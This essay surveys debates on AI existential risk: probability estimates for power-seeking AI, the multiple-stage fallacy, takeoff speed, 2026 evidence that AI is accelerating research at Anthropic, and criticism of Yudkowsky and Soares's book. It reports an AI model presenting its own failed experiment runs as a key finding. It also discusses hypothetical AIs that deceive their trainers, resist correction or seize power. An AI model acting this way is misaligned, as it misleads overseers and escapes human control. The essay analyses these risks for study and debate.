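Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall. He was one of several reviewers who suspected that the method pushes estimates down. Rohin Shah's estimate was close to Carlsmith's. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he filled in the steps before looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3%, which he then thought should be about 4%.

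Thorstad's estimate is so low that Carlsmith used it to illustrate a rule about changing one's mind. A consistent person should never expect, with more than a one-in-ten chance, that their probability will later rise tenfold. Someone at 0.00002% should therefore be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would take them above 0.2%. That is a lot of confidence about one's own future opinions. (Thorstad has since called his figure too generous.)

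The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and far less worried about what would follow. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith points out that multiplying their median answers gives only 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%. The two figures need not match, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the next. He also thought their 40% estimate that humanity losing power would be a catastrophe was largely an ethical judgement, on which he had less reason to defer to forecasters. He moved only slightly towards their views because their written arguments had not persuaded him, their record on such distant questions was less proven, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was.

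Nate Soares of MIRI was the most pessimistic reviewer. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he used a three-step version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix and gave the steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of his hope came from the chance that AI would take longer than he expected.

Soares thought an AI that could do a trillion dollars of damage would usually be able to kill everyone, so a warning on that scale was unlikely. If one came, he expected governments to waste it, as he thought they had wasted the warning from Covid. Carlsmith found the comparison with Covid fairly compelling, and was already considering a higher probability that humanity would lose power. But he also pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that provoked strong reactions against nuclear power. He guessed that he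 gave some weight to the hopeful answer on many questions where Soares was more than 90% confident of the pessimistic one, and that these differences added up.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also objected to the method. Yudkowsky had named the problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, using a forecast by the election analyst Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 1.6% overall. Trump got through the first four. With two stages left, his chance was 25% by Silver's reasoning but 74% in prediction markets.

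Yudkowsky's first complaint, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people forget to condition each stage's probability on success in the earlier stages. Silver was probably still picturing the Trump he had originally expected to fail. A Trump who had survived four stages would evidently be a stronger candidate than Silver had expected, and so would have better odds at the fifth.

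People are also reluctant to assign high probabilities. The Alignment Forum's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that the markets' figure required about an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Anyone who has read about overconfidence may hesitate to write down 90%, and in a long chain of steps, each probability lowered for this reason reduces the final estimate.

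Soares's rule of thumb is that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own estimate also fell when there were more steps, from 77% with three to 69% when he then tried the six-step version.

Carlsmith anticipated this problem. His own three-step version also gave 5%, but he acknowledged that this was a weak test because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. His better reply is that some events do require many things to happen. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it makes sense to break the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities, because a person who estimates the whole thing directly may not notice how many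 parts there are. Doing this well means dividing the argument into steps that are really distinct, and identifying any common cause that would make several of them happen together.

Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and advises against it. He was still criticizing Carlsmith's 5% estimate years later, in a comment under *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, where he said Carlsmith had assumed only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another commenter replied that the 80% was the chance of strong incentives to build a much more specific kind of system, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. But the commenter agreed that Carlsmith had committed the fallacy, because AI could take over even if those incentives were weak. Carlsmith did not think the scenarios he had left out came close to half of the total risk, so in his view including them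 would less than double his estimate.

### Whether doom or survival needs more to go right

Carlsmith also tried reversing his argument to estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and got 95%. This did not reassure Soares, because catastrophe still required every step to happen, so humanity was safe if any one of them failed.

Soares offered a different structure, with made-up numbers. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years of preparation (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a research culture that approaches alignment seriously and competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Moderate estimates for each condition now produce a pessimistic result, because survival requires all three. Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that all three conditions were necessary. For instance, a field that isn't very competent might still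 solve an easy problem.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares gives a fuller argument for his estimate that the chance of ruin within our lifetimes is over 90%. He argues that survival requires many things to go right, so there are many ways to fail. Some organisation must know how to use AGI to prevent other people from destroying the world with it, and must have time to build its system safely. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody must leak the technology to a less careful group.

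He concedes that these conditions are correlated and that some can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination. The chance of survival must therefore be higher than the product of their probabilities. He thinks most of the correlation comes from how competent people are in general, and he considers the response to Covid a bad sign. If humanity became much more competent at handling AGI than it seems to be at everything else, his argument would fail.

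A commenter called titotal replied that Soares's story of doom has missing steps of its own. Soares treats it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, but doesn't list this as a premise. An AI could also do things its developers don't want without causing human extinction. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered that evolution barely selected human brains for science and that a machine built for it should easily do better. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) adds that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, could be enough for AI to quickly outperform people. But an AI that outperforms people at science would not necessarily defeat them, so the step titotal found missing still needs an argument.

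*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many routes to the same outcome can make an estimate too high. Someone who gives each of ten independent routes to disaster a 10% chance implies a 65% chance that at least one happens. If the true chance of each is 2%, the answer should have been 18%.

The same argument reappeared in responses to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. A reader called Nostream put the risk at 10–20%, reasoning that an error in any one of several of the book's claims would be enough to lower the estimate. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this treats the danger as if it depended on every one of those claims being true.

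One can describe almost any future as needing many conditions, so describing it that way shows very little about how likely it is. The estimate depends on what happens when a condition fails. Carlsmith expects that if some step in his story fails, people will mostly cope, at least until 2070, whereas Soares expects that if some safeguard in his story fails, everyone will die. They disagree about the default outcome, and neither could have derived his view of it by multiplying probabilities.

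### Uncertainty about every step

Everyone so far has put one number on each step, though few would defend their numbers very firmly. Alex Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that taking this uncertainty seriously makes the typical estimate much lower. Bates posted the essay on the EA Forum as Froolow and entered it in a contest held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%, and he thinks it more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

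Suppose, as a simple example, that a catastrophe requires three steps, and that the true probability of each is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. This gives eight equally likely combinations. If all three steps are at 90%, the risk is 73%. In the other seven combinations, at least one step is at 10%, so the risk is about 8% or less. The ordinary average of the eight risks is 12.5%, which is higher than seven of them. Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean, which gives more weight to very low values. The geometric mean in this example is about 3%.

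The main objection is that nobody knows which combination is the real one. An insurer covering many such cases would have to pay out in 12.5% of them, and would go bankrupt if it set its premiums for 3%. One commenter on *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* asked whether any meaning of probability would justify a geometric mean across possible worlds. Another replied that it is a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, though Toby Ord had disputed this. But combining several people's guesses at one number is a different problem from averaging over the ways the world might be, and the ordinary average seems right for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

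The example also depends on the steps being independent. If something like general human incompetence makes all three probabilities high or low together, the average risk rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. Bates took the structure of the argument as given, and agreed in the comments that the broader risk of somebody inventing AI and something bad following was substantially higher than 1.6%. His practical advice doesn't depend on that figure. If the danger is concentrated in a minority of possible worlds, funders should spend more on finding out whether ours is one of them.

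### What the multiplication can settle

Writing down the steps helps show where two people disagree. Companies are now clearly trying to build the kind of AI agent Carlsmith had in mind, so a reader might set his first two steps to 100%. With his other figures unchanged, the result is about 10%. The superforecasters' estimate would change by even fewer percentage points, because nearly all of their optimism is about what happens after somebody deploys a dangerous system. More evidence that AI is advancing quickly would therefore do little by itself to narrow the gap between their estimate and Soares's.

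Dividing the argument into steps can also help researchers see where to look for evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) recasts Carlsmith's premises as closely related claims, some of which researchers can study in existing systems, such as whether an AI knows that it is an AI and knows whether it is in training or in use. These studies can't measure how often humanity loses control of the world, because that has never happened. People have to estimate the probability from their broader views about how AI will develop, and much of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates comes from how suddenly each expects AI to become powerful.

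## How fast AI might improve itself, and why that divides people

The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is usually called takeoff. If it takes twenty years, people will have many chances to watch AI fail and fix what went wrong while it is still too weak to take over, but if it takes two months, they may have hardly any. Those who expect a fast takeoff mostly expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

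### How AI research could feed on itself

AI companies make progress by using more chips and by improving their software, meaning the algorithms and training methods that determine how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power. Once AI can do software research, each improvement gives the company more or better researchers to look for the next one. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each one usually takes more work than the last.

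Imagine a company with a fixed stock of chips whose researchers are all AIs. It has just spent 12 months doubling the efficiency of its AI software, so the same chips can now run twice as many researchers. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much work, it takes 1.5/2 as long, or 9 months. The one after that takes just under 7 months. If this pattern continues, the company completes ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, in under four years. If each doubling instead requires three times as much work as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. Progress accelerates only if each doubling requires less than twice the work of the one before.

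Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45. Under this formula, doubling the researchers without adding chips multiplies progress by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. In the example with 1.5 times as much work, the second doubling would take 12.3 months instead of 9, and the explosion would stall.

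This is probably too pessimistic, because more efficient software lets some experiments use less compute, and better researchers waste fewer experiments. Still, some experiments take a long time whoever designs them. Adding researchers does not shorten a three-month training run, though they may find a smaller experiment that answers the same question.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about takeoff in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, their shared blog. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find the right insights and improve its system from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours, while the rest of the world had nothing comparable. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where the reaction stayed small until each splitting atom set off, on average, slightly more than one other. His main evidence was human evolution. Human brains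 are only a few times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet chimpanzees have no science. Evolution produced that difference without getting better at designing brains, whereas an AI might get better at designing AI.

Hanson agreed that growth could accelerate enormously, and thought the world economy might one day double every month or so. He doubted that one project would capture the gains. Farming and industry had also made growth much faster, but people copied and traded the new techniques, so no single village or firm left everyone else behind. He thought a mind's power comes mostly from a huge stock of particular knowledge. He expected many firms to build up this knowledge and sell it to each other, and a project that tried to do everything alone to fall behind them.

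Neither man predicted modern AI very well. Hanson expected people to copy human brains into computers before anyone wrote software of equal ability, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Modern systems instead acquire most of their knowledge by applying fairly general learning methods to vast amounts of data, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. But the leading systems came from companies that spent billions on chips, with rivals close behind them and customers paying for each new version. That fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's idea that a handful of people with little money might make the breakthrough. Their main disagreement, about what happens once AI runs the research, is still unresolved.

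### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

Paul Christiano also expected AI to speed up its own development, but he thought the change would be continuous. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is brilliant at research, somebody will build one that is slightly worse but already valuable enough for companies to compete over. Those companies will have made most of the easy improvements already, which leaves little room for a sudden jump. He called a takeoff "slow" if world output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, though even that growth would be far faster than any in history.

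Yudkowsky expected thresholds, where an AI might be of little use for research until it acquired some missing ability and then become enormously useful. He also thought that regulation and slow adoption would keep AI from transforming the economy before the world ended, so there might be no warning in world output.

When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this at length in autumn 2021, they struggled to find anything to bet on because they expected similar things over the next few years. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Christiano gave at most an 8% chance that an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores by solving five of the six problems. Christiano had also given a 4% chance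 that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which neither system did.

Yudkowsky won, but only narrowly, since he had also thought a gold medal unlikely. Someone who had trusted the two men equally on such questions should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. The result is better evidence that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress than that progress comes in jumps, because Google DeepMind's system had reached a silver-medal score the year before.

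### MacAskill's estimate, and what speed does to the risk

William MacAskill takes the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously but expects a fairly small one. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years did at the pace when he made the estimate. He gives a much larger explosion a 10–20% chance. Others, including Carl Shulman, expect a larger one than he does, and MacAskill says this may explain much of why he is more optimistic than them.

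Squeezing three to five years of progress into one would still be alarming, but it would leave time to test each generation of systems and use it to help check the next. Squeezing ten or more years into one would leave much less time. MacAskill also thinks how an explosion happens matters much more than when. He leans slightly towards thinking faster progress now is good, though he says he keeps changing his mind. One reason is that an explosion that starts earlier would start with fewer chips and so might not go as far.

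Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, argues in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* that MIRI's case doesn't depend on speed. Herd doesn't speak for MIRI, but as he understands its reasoning, an AI whose goals don't match ours closely enough will eventually outsmart us, whether that takes a day or a hundred years.

This is right if the goals stay wrong however long people have to work on them. Herd is more hopeful about that because he expects systems like today's to improve slowly enough for people to stop them near human level, correct them and get their help in aligning the next version. He says this would not work at all in a very fast takeoff. A commenter replied that an AI creative enough to help with the hard parts of alignment must come from a process that already produces creative intelligence, and that this process will probably go on quickly to produce something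 much smarter. A slow takeoff is therefore most reassuring to people who expect the extra time to be useful. Herd thinks MIRI's pessimism depends heavily on the belief that people and institutions would waste that time.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Until recently there was little direct evidence about the feedback loop, and some of it counted against an explosion. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster (METR, 2025). The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about how much current tools speed up work, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI is helping them.

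By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, calculated that this implies each researcher's effective output has at least doubled, if code is still as good and as concise as it was (Kwa 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is much stronger evidence. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data, including the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the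 models did not explain the acceleration.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

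Doubling the overall pace would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates its size. Progress also depends on training compute, which AI assistance does not make grow any faster, so software progress must more than double in speed. Cotra puts the speed-up needed at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If they matter equally and computing power for experiments does not grow any faster, labour productivity has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the required increase is now about 10 times.

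Ten times the productivity is better than ten times the staff, who would get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's guess. The agreement isn't very strong evidence, because METR's own trial showed that such reports can be badly wrong, and modest changes to the assumptions would change the guess a lot.

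Tadepalli thinks AI caused less of the acceleration. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to below half. METR had ruled out training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli is talking about the computing power used for experiments. If he is right, further acceleration depends more on how quickly Anthropic can get chips, and software alone is less likely to produce an explosion.

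Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires that the pace of progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI. The company told prospective investors that it might be about to meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

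### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

The most dramatic response came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the more worried reviewers of Carlsmith's report. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described an intelligence explosion in 2027. By 2026 the group was forecasting later dates. That August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with this technology would rather use AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without any AI.

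In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development by a substantial amount. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their biggest single reason was METR's report, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, putting the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

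They checked this with several simple extrapolations. One extended the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run and what to make of the results. Even assuming no further acceleration, it gave a date of the end of 2027 or earlier. Another extended the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff and gave mid-2028. The estimates agree fairly well, but several use data from the same company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

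Lifland and colleagues also took their more detailed model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. Half of these reached the superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. The forecast moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, to match the slower pace earlier in the year. I would not put much weight on the February date. Even in the most aggressive version of the model, a speed-up as large as 1.7 times had less than a 4% chance, so the simulations that produced it may have done so for the wrong reasons.

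The group's forecasts have now been wrong in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Less than three months later, METR's report surprised the three forecasters.

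Greenblatt also underestimated the speed-up, having expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) Mowshowitz was not very surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that their internal evidence pointed this way. He thought anyone who now had to change their view a lot had made a mistake earlier.

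The new figures also give some reason to think MacAskill's estimate, which he made before METR's report, is too low. If AI has already doubled the pace while people still do much of the research, reaching three to five times the old pace would be a modest further gain from full automation. His estimate could still be right if ideas quickly get harder to find or chips run short.

### Reasons to expect a slower takeoff

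Many forecasters outside the two movements expect AGI much later. In spring 2026, the median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happened at all. The demanding definition required a commercially available system to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel answered before METR's report, and its shorter-range forecasts already looked slow by May, when one Anthropic model had nearly reached the level that the median expert expected at the end of the year.

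Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has more direct evidence that something is missing. Its staff gave leading models tasks from their own work and graded the results as they would a colleague's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, but that the work on every task would have needed revision or rejection. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

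In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human researcher who did this would waste computing power and might lead colleagues to pursue a false result. The problem persists in newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November and found that none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

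These results are compatible with METR's. Anthropic can speed up its research a great deal by having AI write code and run analyses while people choose the experiments and catch the mistakes. It also has unreleased models that are better than the ones Epoch tested. But as AI takes over the well-defined work, human judgement takes up a larger share of the remaining time. If that judgement stays hard to automate, the acceleration should level off. The AI Futures Project assumes in its extrapolation that AI's judgement will keep improving at the recent rate.

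In one sign of how quickly this can change, Hong and colleagues had to drop a basic chart-making task because a model usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders cannot check whether METR's researchers looked at the kind of judgement the models lacked in Epoch's tests.

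## Whether training and testing will keep powerful AI aligned

A company that lets AI do most of its research will depend on training and testing to keep each new generation of systems aligned. Current methods work fairly well on current chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the best-known argument that such methods will fail on a superintelligence. Many of its sharpest critics are rationalists and effective altruists who also worry about AI.

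### The argument of the book

Engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, give it tasks, and use an algorithm to change the numbers slightly in whatever direction would have improved the score. After enough rounds, the system does the tasks well. The engineers can look up any of the numbers but mostly don't know what they do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that companies grow AIs rather than craft them.

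This kind of training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can lead to the same behaviour. An assistant may give helpful answers because it cares about its users, because it cares only about high ratings, or because it has worked out that its developers will retrain it if it is unhelpful. The training algorithm uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish between these aims.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but it gave people hunger, lust and a taste for status instead of a wish to spread genes. For a very long time, these drives helped spread genes anyway. Then people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, and could satisfy the drives without having children or consuming calories. Someone who knew only what evolution was selecting for could hardly have predicted this.

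Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) describes how the book applies this to AI, using a chatbot called Mink that its makers train to keep people chatting. In the simplest case, a superintelligent Mink would cage humans and make them chat all day while expressing delight. If its aims were slightly different, it would prefer artificial chat partners and have no use for humans. Or meaningless strings of text might trigger its sense of a good conversation more strongly than any conversation does, much as opioids affect people, and it would spend eternity having other AIs send it those strings. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to have many such complications.

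None of this would show up in training. A weak Mink can't cage anyone or build its own chat partners, so pleasant conversation with users is the best way to achieve its aims. It might not even be lying about those aims. Alexander compares it to a person who has never heard of opioids and honestly says she wants normal human things. Some complications might appear only after the system has thought about its aims for a long time or built other AIs.

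The last step in the argument is that a superintelligence with strange aims would use the world's resources to pursue them, and keeping people alive and happy is unlikely to be the most efficient way to do so. Humanity would have to get the AI's aims right the first time, because a superintelligence able to take over would not let anyone correct it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explains the difficulty with an analogy in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose a ruler says his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The general's good conduct with ten soldiers is weak evidence of what he will do once he has enough soldiers to win.

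Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should halt the race to superintelligence worldwide. A reviewer for Lawfare thought they had left three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Objections from rationalists and effective altruists are mostly about the first and third questions.

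### Evolution, breeding and upbringing

In his review of the book, William MacAskill accepts that evolution shows training doesn't automatically produce the aims you trained for, but he thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment will be. This is because evolution didn't select creatures for whether they would keep maximising their offspring in new surroundings, whereas developers are trying to make AIs that behave well in new surroundings. Developers can watch a system in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to trip it up. They can also shape it in much finer detail than natural selection could, partly see what is going on inside it, and train against a general desire for power, which evolution favoured.

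Paul Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding, which he made in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to an earlier Yudkowsky essay. If somebody bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, Christiano expects they quite likely would do both across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans then carefully ran the programme, he thinks the breeding might plausibly stop working only far beyond present human abilities.

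Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two machine-learning researchers, are more optimistic than either. Pope argues that evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training, because it selected genes, and genes give a brain only some crude drives. The brain learns its particular values over a lifetime, and AI training resembles that learning. No brain ever received a reward for spreading genes as such, so it is not surprising that few people care about it. Belrose and Pope also point out that developers can inspect and change every connection in an artificial network. Parents can't do this to a child's brain, and most children still turn out reasonably decent.

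Bensinger replies that the case doesn't rest on evolution. Training for success tends to produce a jumble of internal drives that together happen to produce good performance, and he sees plenty of signs of this in present systems. Developers' fixes mostly seem to mask problems, and his example is restrictions that hold until users write in Portuguese. He agrees that engineers have tools evolution lacked, but he thinks those tools are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to superintelligence. Being able to change every connection is also less useful if you don't know which ones to change.

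Some defenders of the book say the breeding comparison leaves out the step that worries them most, when an AI gains far more power than it had in training. Breeders select dogs for life as dogs, and a dog bred to be friendly never gains that kind of power.

None of these comparisons settles much. Breeding suggests that good behaviour can extend somewhat beyond the conditions people selected for, but in evolution, drives seem able to serve a purpose for hundreds of thousands of years and then stop serving it within a few generations of a new technology. Christiano calls the lesson of breeding "much more tentative", which seems about right for evolution too.

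### What people can learn before the first critical try

Christiano, who is known as a relative optimist, agrees with much of the pessimists' case. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He agrees that once AIs are capable enough, those with a very wide range of motives would do well in training, because doing well is how an AI keeps its influence. He also thinks no current plan for alignment has a particularly high chance of working without a lot of trial and error.

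He disagrees with Yudkowsky over whether the trial and error can happen in time. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first one where failure would be fatal. But he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can't learn anything useful from earlier failures. Researchers can build small-scale models of alignment failures, including AIs that behave well in order to deceive their trainers, and study them before the stakes are so high. They can also keep training a system as it improves, rather than train a weak one and hope its aims survive a sudden leap in intelligence.

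Christiano also expects that long before any AI could overpower everyone, AIs will be suggesting research ideas and finding flaws in them, both for alignment and for making AI more capable. People could use ideas they would never have had themselves, because in most fields it is much easier to check a solution than to find one.

Bensinger expects humans and weaker-than-human AIs to make "basically none" of the necessary progress if companies race ahead. He thinks the problem needs a deep new understanding of how intelligence works, and that an AI too weak to notice that its own aims differ from ours is probably too weak to supply it. He compares slower AI progress to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold.

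His argument is stronger if alignment needs one great insight than if it consists of many smaller jobs. METR's findings at Anthropic fit Christiano's expectation that AI will speed up research before it can take over. But most of that research makes AI more capable. AI may help less with alignment than with capabilities, because it is much harder to tell whether a new system has the right aims than whether a program runs faster.

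Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, thinks the book's argument depends on a sudden jump in AI ability, which it hardly defends. In *More Was Possible* (2025), she argues that if AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right. Alexander has a similar complaint about the book's fictional disaster, in which a company runs an AI called Sable on all its chips for 16 hours using a new technique that makes it much smarter. He thinks the book doesn't justify this assumption, which turns a story about many gradually improving AIs into one about a single AI that abruptly becomes dangerous.

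Bensinger says Yudkowsky and Soares based the 16-hour run on the behaviour of OpenAI's o3, and that Sable then gets stuck at around human level. In his example, the general gets his army gradually, but the ruler still has no safe way to test him with an army large enough to win. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that several competing AIs of similar power would make things worse, because their developers would have less time for safety. In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier later conceded that she had overstated the point about a runaway intelligence explosion. She still thinks the book's scenario makes no sense without a fairly radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems.

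Gradual progress in AI seems to help more than Bensinger allows. An AI's behavior is a good guide to how it will behave when it is slightly more capable, provided its values don't change too, though Bensinger thinks they would. If there are many AIs, some will misjudge their strength and try to seize power too early, and developers will learn from those failed attempts, but they will get no such warning from AIs that wait.

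### Irrelevant or insufficient

Collier says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that studying present systems can't teach us anything about superintelligence. Bensinger calls this a common misreading and credits Joe Collman with the correction that Yudkowsky and Soares consider such work insufficient, not irrelevant.

Present alignment work could be relevant to powerful AI and still be insufficient. Someone who trains for Everest on a hill near her house gets fitter, which will help her climb, but that may well not be enough, because she can't learn there how her body copes with thin air. Money spent on irrelevant alignment work would be wasted, but insufficient work may still improve the odds that powerful AI stays aligned, and the question is by how much.

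In his answer to Bensinger, MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that all the available work won't be enough, including help from AIs near human level, extra time gained by keeping untrustworthy AIs under control, and deals with those AIs. Anyone who thinks only a global halt would make a meaningful difference has to believe that all of this together barely changes the odds. MacAskill wants people to try nearly everything that might reduce the risk.

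So the distinction answers Collier's criticism but makes near-certainty of doom harder to defend. Bensinger's best reply is that solutions may exist in principle, but firms competing to ship products won't find them, because they patch each problem superficially, move on to the next, and drop their safety promises when these become inconvenient. Christiano agrees with much of this. He says companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

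Buck Shlegeris considers the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of misalignment for a general audience. But he expects the world to change in important ways before anyone builds superintelligence, and he thinks these changes could affect whether everyone dies.

### Living with an AI whose aims are slightly wrong

MacAskill also says that present AIs are imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned, and that a future AI might be the same. He imagines a superintelligence that ultimately wants only paperclips but dislikes risk, so it prefers a guaranteed amount of resources to a 50% chance of twice as much and a 50% chance of nothing. Such an AI might accept a salary from humans rather than gamble on taking over the world.

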